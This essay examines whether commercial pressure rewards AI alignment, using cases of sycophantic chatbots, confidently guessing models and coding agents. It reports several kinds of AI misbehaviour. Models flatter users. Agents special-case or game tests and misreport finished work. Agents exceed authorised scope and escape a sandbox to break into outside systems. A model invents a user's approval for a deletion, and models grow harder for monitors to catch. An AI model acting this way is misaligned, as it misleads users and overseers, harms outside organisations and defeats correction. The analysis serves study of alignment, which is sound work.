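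There is also some doubt about how much these methods improve safety. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that several earlier methods, including SafeChain and STAR-1, made final answers safer without reliably making the reasoning behind them safer. The paper's own method improved both, apparently without making the model less helpful. A customer who reads only the answer would have little reason to pay for safer reasoning.

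Reviews have become less pessimistic about the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable sacrifice of ability, and notes that a slight loss remained after the remedies of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The newer results seem to fit this second view better, provided that "usefulness" takes false refusals into account.

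### Money and delay

Training large models to follow instructions has therefore improved their performance, while training them to refuse requests has reduced it. Newer methods have cut that loss to around a point in average score on tests of ability, though the models also refuse some harmless requests.

The development tax looks small if one counts only computing. Huang and colleagues needed 10 minutes on eight high-end chips for DirectRefusal and 15 minutes for SafeChain. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips to train DeepSeek-R1, but that 671-billion-parameter model is also far more expensive to build. These figures don't include salaries.

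However, the method that took the fewest resources did the most damage. To avoid that damage, Sun and colleagues had to mix in ordinary reasoning problems, use a strong model to write examples of careful refusals, and use other models to write grading guidelines and grade the answers. Developers can therefore reduce the performance tax by accepting a higher development tax, but a company in a hurry may choose not to.

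None of these studies measured the time-to-deployment tax. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward and chat models roughly once a week with fresh feedback, which suggests a round of alignment work can be quick once the raters and the code are in place. This fits Leike's estimate that the delay had shrunk since GPT-3. But if each round of capability training undoes earlier safety work, as learning to reason did for s1.1-32B, developers have to repeat that work before every major release, and the delay might never disappear entirely.

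### The argument for a negative tax

AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, made the case for a negative alignment tax in a 2024 essay. Its main evidence was RLHF, which the leading developers all use, probably because they couldn't compete without it rather than because they fear a catastrophe. AE Studio argues that since companies will build more capable systems anyway, researchers should look for more techniques like RLHF.

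AE Studio accepts that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work for much more powerful systems. It is more excited about building systems that consider other people's interests whenever they plan, which might make them safer and better at working with people. The evidence for this approach is much thinner than for RLHF.

AE Studio has a commercial interest in the argument. In 2025 it urged the American government to fund neglected alignment research, the kind it does itself, and presented such research as a competitive advantage. It listed ten papers as evidence that alignment work can improve performance, including one by Lin and colleagues that found a pronounced alignment tax and a way to reduce it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which produced the most favourable results on RLHF, also had an interest in showing that their methods made better products.

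On LessWrong, several readers objected to treating RLHF as one technique with one alignment tax. One pointed out that post-training taught GPT-4 to answer questions, which made it more useful and more dangerous, and to withhold dangerous answers, which made it safer and slightly less useful. Another predicted that a developer who told raters to reward only helpfulness would lose no capability and probably gain some. The writers conceded that giving a whole technique a negative tax may be too simple. Later work on refusal training mostly supports these objections.

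A further objection is that alignment work can improve a product and still be a tax in a race, if the same money would improve the product more when spent elsewhere. Suppose $1 million of alignment work would improve a product by 2 points, and the same money spent on a larger model would improve it by 3. A lab that chooses the alignment work then falls behind one that chooses the larger model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment work was a more cost-effective way to serve their customers than training larger models. That may not hold for all later spending, because the easiest gains came first.

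The most important reply is that profitable alignment work can leave dangerous systems easier to build than safe ones. One commenter, for example, thought it was easier to use RLHF to train a spambot whose messages look human and sell things than to train a model that finds and removes spambots.

AE Studio's writers agreed that better products don't by themselves make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They said this is why they want techniques that improve safety and capability together, so that developers who want the capability have to accept the safety. RLHF isn't such a technique, because a developer can run it on helpfulness data alone. Niu and colleagues trained Llama in a similar way, using a simpler method of learning from preferences, and the resulting model complied with most of the harmful requests in their benchmark.

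## A flattering chatbot that users preferred

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and people don't always prefer the answer that serves them best. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is a failure of alignment, but a company whose customers enjoy it has a commercial reason not to fix it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the public noticed, then published two accounts of what went wrong.

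### The update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI had updated the model several times, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI began releasing another such update on 24 April and finished the next day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains a model with several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they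 weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Giving user feedback more weight in the reward can push a model towards flattery even if neither the main signal nor the feedback changes. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, an honest critique scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback counts for 10 percent of the reward, the critique wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The switch happens at about 29 percent.

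Before the release, OpenAI checked the update mainly with offline tests, an A/B test and expert testers. The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, the users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

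Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

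OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. These measures add a little to the development and time-to-deployment taxes. The performance tax is harder to judge, because the less aligned model had been the better product by the company's own measure of what users liked.

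### What people choose in experiments

In most controlled studies, people liked being told they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

They also tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. For every post, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

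In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of such a post and read an AI answer that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one:

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Their own dispute |
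|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

In the third experiment, some of the 801 participants were told that the advice came from a human. Participants trusted the advice more when told this, but sycophantic advice affected their judgement about as much either way.

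These results probably overstate the appeal of flattery, because the comparison chatbot was harsh. In the live chats, its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants might have preferred the supportive version simply because they disliked eight rounds of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

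In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three chatbots, without knowing which was which. One was sycophantic, one challenged them, and a neutral one gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

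So flattery is the most popular choice even when people can pick a neutral alternative, at least for personal advice. But 45 percent of people chose one of the other two options, which is a large market for a company that wants to sell something more candid.

There is weaker evidence that people want more flattery than chatbots already provide. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. One was told to be objective, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one was given no special instructions. Each of 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the one with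 no special instructions.

That version was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of questions where a neutral model would match the user's stated opinion half the time, it did so 72 to 80 percent of the time. A developer that followed these ratings would have a good reason not to make the model less flattering, though no reason to make it more so.

The ratings also don't show what users would do if they knew how accurate each version was. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing the model towards a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the version without instructions 60 percent, and the most sycophantic one 9 percent. The participants never saw these results, and the questions they discussed had no right answer. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree,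 so participants may have rated the objective version lower because it seemed cold. If so, an honest model with a warmer tone might not lose any approval.

Feedback from real users is consistent with the experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that might undermine their ability to make their own decisions. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward the conversations it should worry about most. The study can't show how users would have rated a better answer in the same conversation, and The Decoder's *Daddy", "Master", "Guru*, a news report on the study, describes such conversations as rare.

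### Confident guesses

Sycophancy about facts is closely related to giving a confident answer without knowing whether it's right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep doing this because most tests reward it. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. If a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100, and its guesses on the other 30 are right a fifth of the time, guessing gets it 6 more right answers and 24 wrong ones, for a score of 76, compared with 70 if it admits that it doesn't know.

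Customers may see it differently. If a right answer is worth 1 to them and a wrong one does them harm c, because they act on it or spend time finding the mistake, the guessing model is worth 76 − 24c and the honest one is worth 70. The honest model is better for any c above 0.25. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the honest model is worth 70 and the guessing model 52.

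The honest model is therefore a better product for many buyers but looks worse on a leaderboard. A developer that teaches its model to admit doubt loses 6 points, an alignment tax that comes entirely from how people score the test. Taking off a point for each wrong answer would remove the tax, because guessing would then raise a model's expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate leaderboards, since another test for made-up answers would leave the old incentive to guess in place. No single developer can do this for the whole industry, but it would be a far smaller burden than most ways of slowing a race.

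Changing the tests might not be enough, because people reward confidence too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. However, research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) suggests that larger models can judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right, so they often have the information they need to hold back when they are likely to be wrong.

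### When the harm becomes visible

Flattery and guessing both sell because customers pay for what they notice when they use the product. They can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, clear and confident, but often not whether it is one-sided or wrong, since they may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

Flattery also makes it harder for users to find out that they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with 557 people and a version of a classic puzzle. In the classic puzzle, the player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and has to work out the rule. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might ask for more examples and get 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Each example fits both this idea and the real rule, which is just that the numbers increase, so the player grows surer of the wrong answer. In the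 study, a chatbot with no special instructions made people less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. It also found that people enjoyed the validation, but that the one-sided selection of facts made their views more extreme. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer might be able to keep most of the enjoyment and avoid most of the harm with a chatbot that is kind to users and gives them both sides.

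More experience may not correct the mistake either. The longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot kept getting higher ratings than the others for being helpful and understanding. By the end, its users were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Someone who felt this small effect would be more likely to blame their friends than the chatbot.

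Some of the harm falls on people other than the customer. When participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support. The person who doesn't get the apology isn't using the chatbot and can't switch to another one. This is an externality, so even a perfectly informed customer might not pay to prevent it.

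The April episode is the best evidence on the other side. Users complained within days, and OpenAI voluntarily withdrew the update, although its own user tests had favoured it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it a big story and said several journalists were already asking him about it. Users in the A/B test had rated the model while using it, whereas the public could compare screenshots and discuss them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, as they do when someone learns that a friend's praise was insincere.

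But the backlash was against a sudden change. Cheng and colleagues' experiments used Reddit disputes in which GPT-4o had sided with a writer whom the community had condemned. That version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, five months before the update, and drew no comparable outcry. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, many users said that they missed its warmth and asked for it back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. They weren't asking for the April update, and people can like warmth without liking flattery. Still, their response shows that customers can object when a company removes an agreeable personality as well as when it makes one too agreeable.

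Since then at least one developer has reported progress. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, including 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems in which users push back in the same ways, and trained newer models on them. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell on other subjects.

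These are Anthropic's own figures, graded by its own model, and it says it can't tell how much of the fall came from the new training. It also didn't report whether users liked the new answers as much. The results for GPT-5.4-mini, another 2026 model, are less encouraging. Naveed and Fain asked it for feedback on the same piece of work with and without a comment that the user really liked the work. Where the two responses differed in tone, the one after the comment was more positive 95 percent of the time. Developers seem able to reduce sycophancy at modest expense when they work on it, but newer models don't lose it automatically.

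Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they recommend that regulators require sycophancy audits before release. The evidence supports the narrower claim that public embarrassment can stop extreme sycophancy, but ordinary sycophancy persists because users like it, or at least don't object.

### Private users and professional buyers

No study in this literature directly compares people who use a chatbot privately with organisations that buy one for work, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. Flattery may satisfy somebody who wants comfort after an argument, whereas the travel agency in Tsoy's model loses money when its chatbot is wrong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT and found that users who wanted accuracy complained that its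 habit of agreeing with every correction made it useless for analysis. However, only about 1.3 percent of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust.

The closest experiment to office work is Naveed and Fain's second, in which 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. The emails improved by similar amounts with each version, and their final quality differed by at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale after adjustment. An employer who judged the assistants by the finished emails would have had no reason to pay more for an honest or a flattering one. The task was easy, though, and the choice of version would probably matter more in work where a user can be badly wrong.

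A professional buyer could still miss the difference, because all four versions got between 53 and 54 percent right on a standard test of general knowledge. The versions differed only when somebody argued with them, so a buyer would have to test for that.

Workplace assistants are also usually paid for by someone other than the person using them. An employee may enjoy hearing that a draft contract is excellent, but the employer bears the losses if it isn't. An employer can choose the more honest product by tracking mistakes, but asking staff which assistant they like best will produce the same kind of feedback that misled OpenAI.

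## Coding agents that cheat and agents that exceed their instructions

An employer can judge a coding agent by whether its programs work, which is more reliable than asking staff whether they like it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) But the usual way to check a program is to run tests on it, and a model can learn to pass the tests without writing a program that works. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing the task.

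### Passing a test without solving the problem

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an example from an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers asked it to write a function that calculates the area under a curve between two points, and gave it four tests. They deliberately made the fourth test wrong, so that it expected 0.1526 when the true area is about 0.8427.

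Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function for computing the area under a curve, but couldn't work out why the fourth test failed. It then special-cased all four tests, adding lines that recognise the curves in the tests and return the expected numbers, and said that the function worked. The new version was worse than the one it replaced. For example, the area under x² is 1/3 between 0 and 1 but about 2.67 between 0 and 2, and the line Sonnet 3.7 added for x² returns 1/3 for any range.

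Training can produce this behaviour because automatic graders often reward code that passes the tests. If a test is faulty or too hard, a model can earn the full reward by special-casing it but gets nothing for honestly reporting failure.

Customers dislike coding agents that cheat because they pay for the work and then pay someone to find out that it is fake. They may discover the problem only after wrong figures have reached an invoice, but they usually do discover it. A program that gives the wrong answer is also much easier to complain about than an assistant that is a bit too agreeable. So developers have a commercial reason to reduce this kind of cheating.

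### Cheating rates in successive models

Anthropic measures cheating with coding tasks that look ordinary but cannot be completed honestly, because a test is faulty or a component is missing. It runs them both with a plain request and with an added instruction not to cheat and to report any problem with the task. Anthropic published the figures for the first three models below. Those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, and those for Opus 4.7 come from the website All Things How.

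| Model | Cheated after a plain request | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Anthropic may have changed the tasks between 2025 and 2026, so the last three rows may not be strictly comparable with the first three. The 2026 percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 tasks. If there were 40 tasks, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 by three tasks after a plain request, which could be chance.

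The two Claude 4 models mostly stopped cheating when told not to, a big change from Sonnet 3.7. With that instruction, Opus 4 left its correct function alone and told the user that the fourth test in the example was wrong. Cheating has fallen more slowly when the request doesn't include the instruction, and the instruction did little to reduce cheating by Opus 4.6. On a separate set of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same instruction raised Opus 4.6's cheating rate from 24 to 31.6 percent.

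These tasks exaggerate how often customers would see cheating, since most real requests are possible. But they resemble a common situation in which a customer asks for something that can't work because of a mistake they haven't noticed. The most valuable answer then describes the mistake.

Anthropic got the improvement in the Claude 4 models by monitoring training more closely, teaching human reviewers to spot cheating, and changing the tasks so that their instructions matched what the grader rewarded. All of this adds to the development tax. But a model learns more about programming when it can't cheat the grader, so some of the spending probably also produced better code.

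The problem returns when developers train models on new kinds of task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In training, the model cheated successfully at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. But a few of its computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords, and the habit spread to tasks that had never rewarded it. When Anthropic tested for this habit, Mythos 5.1 and every earlier model it tried guessed at login details in every run. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

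### When cheating leads to other misconduct

Special-cased code is a bug that customers can find, but a model that learns to cheat may also learn other behavior that customers wouldn't find. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by adding documents to its training text or by describing the tricks in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were easy to cheat on.

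The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and went along with people who had malicious plans. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on software for a safety project, it deliberately sabotaged the work 12 percent of the time.

They then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer that tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the training had fixed it.

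The researchers found three remedies that worked:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that didn't learn to cheat didn't develop the other misconduct either.
- **More varied safety training.** Including agent tasks as well as chats extended the good behaviour to agent work.
- **Permission to cheat.** The researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated on more than 99 percent of tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

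Giving the model permission to cheat, a technique called inoculation prompting, probably works because cheating then becomes part of following instructions. Without permission, the model is rewarded for doing something it has reason to think is wrong, and what it learns carries over to other kinds of wrongdoing.

The study supports the optimistic view of commercial pressure in one respect. Customers want agents that don't cheat, and in this experiment a developer that prevented cheating would also have prevented sabotage that customers might never notice. This is the spillover from profitable to residual safety that lowers the danger in a race. But a developer that reduced cheating only in the finished product, after the model had learned it in training, could leave the other misconduct in place.

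The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. The researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks vulnerable to it, and they did not release the model to customers.

### How cheating changes measured ability

Cheating can also make it hard to know how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its set of software tasks and got three very different answers:

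| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code showing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If cheating counts as success, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider either result a robust measurement.

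The way testers score cheating can even decide whether alignment work looks like a cost or a benefit. Say an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 properly, cheats on 25 and admits defeat on 15. Alignment work then stops the cheating, and the agent solves 5 of those 25 tasks properly and admits that it can't do the other 20. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

| | Before | After | Apparent effect of alignment work |
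|---|---|---|---|
| Score if cheating counts as success | 85 | 65 | loss of 20 points |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 60 | 65 | gain of 5 points |

A buyer who runs the agent on real work gets results closer to the second row. Before the alignment work, the buyer receives 85 tasks marked as finished and has to check them all to find the 25 that aren't. Afterwards, the buyer receives 65 and can rely on them. But if buyers choose an agent by its score on a public test, and the testers don't catch the cheating, the honest agent looks 20 points worse. The test then creates the alignment tax, as it did for models that abstain instead of guessing.

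OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it cheated, and later used it as the baseline for its next model. Customers evidently tolerate some cheating in an otherwise very useful product.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives the company's reasons. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

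This is the clearest case so far of an alignment failure stopping a sale. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on its predecessor in a way customers would have noticed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", where an agent stops before finishing a task. But the model also continued without permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain described balancing the two problems as difficult.

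Cheating and exceeding instructions are closely related. An agent that meets an obstacle can stop, ask, or look for a way round it. Training that rewards finished tasks makes the agent more likely to look for a way round, whether the obstacle is a missing file or a rule. If a developer can only make its agents less lazy by also making them less obedient, agents that stay within scope will perform worse.

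The delay was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so the time-to-deployment tax was between two and a half and seven weeks. OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra income a better model would have brought in.

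In October, OpenAI also launched a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new model is more likely than the old one to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and what is blocking its progress. OpenAI gives entering invoice details into accounting software as an example of a job for Terra. A company that hands over this job needs to know that the agent won't do anything else to its accounts and will report any invoices it couldn't read.

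It isn't clear how much of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was commercial. Regulators, journalists and rival companies were watching OpenAI closely after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, so it had several reasons to be careful. According to the OpenAI system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had given the accuracy of reports as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1. Its standard may be that a new model mustn't be much worse than the one already on sale, which would keep alignment from slipping without doing much to improve it.

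### Pauses in training

OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, after its agents took unauthorised actions outside the company. In July, agents being tested for hacking ability got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release.

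On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached the internet during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI ended the training run about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools.

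OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the company had cut off the models' internet access and set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. The agents found several, which OpenAI fixed. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

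Product value explains these pauses less well than it explains the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The agents were in testing or training, so no customer was using them, and much of the harm fell on organisations that had bought nothing. Race models predict that developers will neglect this kind of externality. OpenAI did not entirely neglect it, but it had to answer for public incidents. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI made up some of the lost time with better defences it would have needed anyway.

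### Whether autonomy makes alignment more profitable

Some optimists argue that the market will reward alignment more as agents become more autonomous. A chatbot only has to please its user, but an agent acts on a company's files and accounts, and a company won't give that access to an agent it can't trust. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much harm a mistake causes.

Imagine an agent whose work is worth $100 an hour. In each hour there is a 1 percent chance that it exceeds its instructions, and alignment work can halve that chance. If exceeding them spoils everything since the last time a person checked, the alignment work is worth far more when the agent runs for longer:

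| Hours between checks | Chance of a spoiled job at 1% an hour | At 0.5% an hour | Saving per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | $0.50 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.9% | $3.80 |
| 40 | 33% | 18% | $14.90 |

If each spoiled job instead costs a fixed $100 however long it ran, the saving per hour falls from $0.50 to $0.37. Autonomy on its own therefore doesn't make alignment more valuable, but it does if it raises the damage one mistake can do, which seems likely for agents with access to a company's money or its customers' data.

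Autonomy also makes the simplest kind of alignment, asking for permission, more burdensome. Suppose a 40-hour job contains 20 points where the agent's authority is unclear, and each question takes 10 minutes of a person's time. Asking every time takes more than three hours, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. If only one of the 20 needs an answer, an agent that can recognise it takes up 10 minutes of the user's time. Customers will pay for this kind of judgement, just as they prefer a model that can tell a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful, but they are less likely to pay for caution in general.

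Buyers can also protect themselves without a better-aligned model by restricting what an agent can reach and blocking suspicious commands. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the internal responses it monitored. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million responses a day could see up to 100 such cases daily. In one of Anthropic's cases the model invented a user's approval for a deletion, and in several others an automatic check blocked the attempt. If such checks stop nearly all attempts, the company has less reason to pay extra for a model that doesn't try to get round restrictions.

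Greater autonomy also increases the harm an agent can do to outsiders, and buyers have little reason to pay to prevent that harm. If an agent finishes a job faster by misusing somebody else's computer, the buyer may be happy with its work until the computer's owner complains.

### Misbehaviour that doesn't show

Even where customers pay for better behaviour, a developer may remove only the misbehaviour that it or its customers can see. Suppose a model cheats on 50 tasks in 1,000 and a monitor catches 40 of them. The developer penalises the model in training whenever the monitor catches it, until the monitor finds nothing. The model may then have stopped cheating, but the monitor would also find nothing if the model still cheated on the 10 tasks where it was never caught, or cheated on all 50 in ways the monitor misses.

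The Claude 4 results hint at this. On hard but solvable coding problems, Anthropic's monitor flagged 44 percent of Sonnet 3.7's answers and only 4 percent of Sonnet 4's. Tests that the models couldn't see showed a smaller improvement, from 23 to 12 percent. This suggests that the monitor's figures alone would overstate the progress. It doesn't prove that Sonnet 4 had learned subtler ways to cheat, because the hidden tests may also count some honest mistakes.

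METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry more that they had learned to avoid detection. It gave OpenAI particular credit for not training against the model's chain of thought. Penalising bad intentions there may only teach a model to stop writing them down.

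OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model was also harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Mint reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute.

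The Institute's tests and OpenAI's measured different things, so both results can be right. An agent could behave better in everyday coding, which is mostly what customers see, and worse when a hacking task gives it an opportunity. The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the passages thezvi quotes, it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

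Anthropic's results are also mixed. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, a fault that customers hate. But the model was also among the best at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing a hidden side task without being noticed. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These abilities don't prove scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

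A developer's method partly determines whether it removes the cause of bad behaviour or only the symptom. Anthropic dropped the training tasks that rewarded password guessing, which removes the reason to learn the habit. Penalising the guesses that a monitor caught would have left that reason in place. Dropping the tasks takes more work, because somebody has to find them among many others. A customer who never sees a guessed password can't tell which method the developer used.

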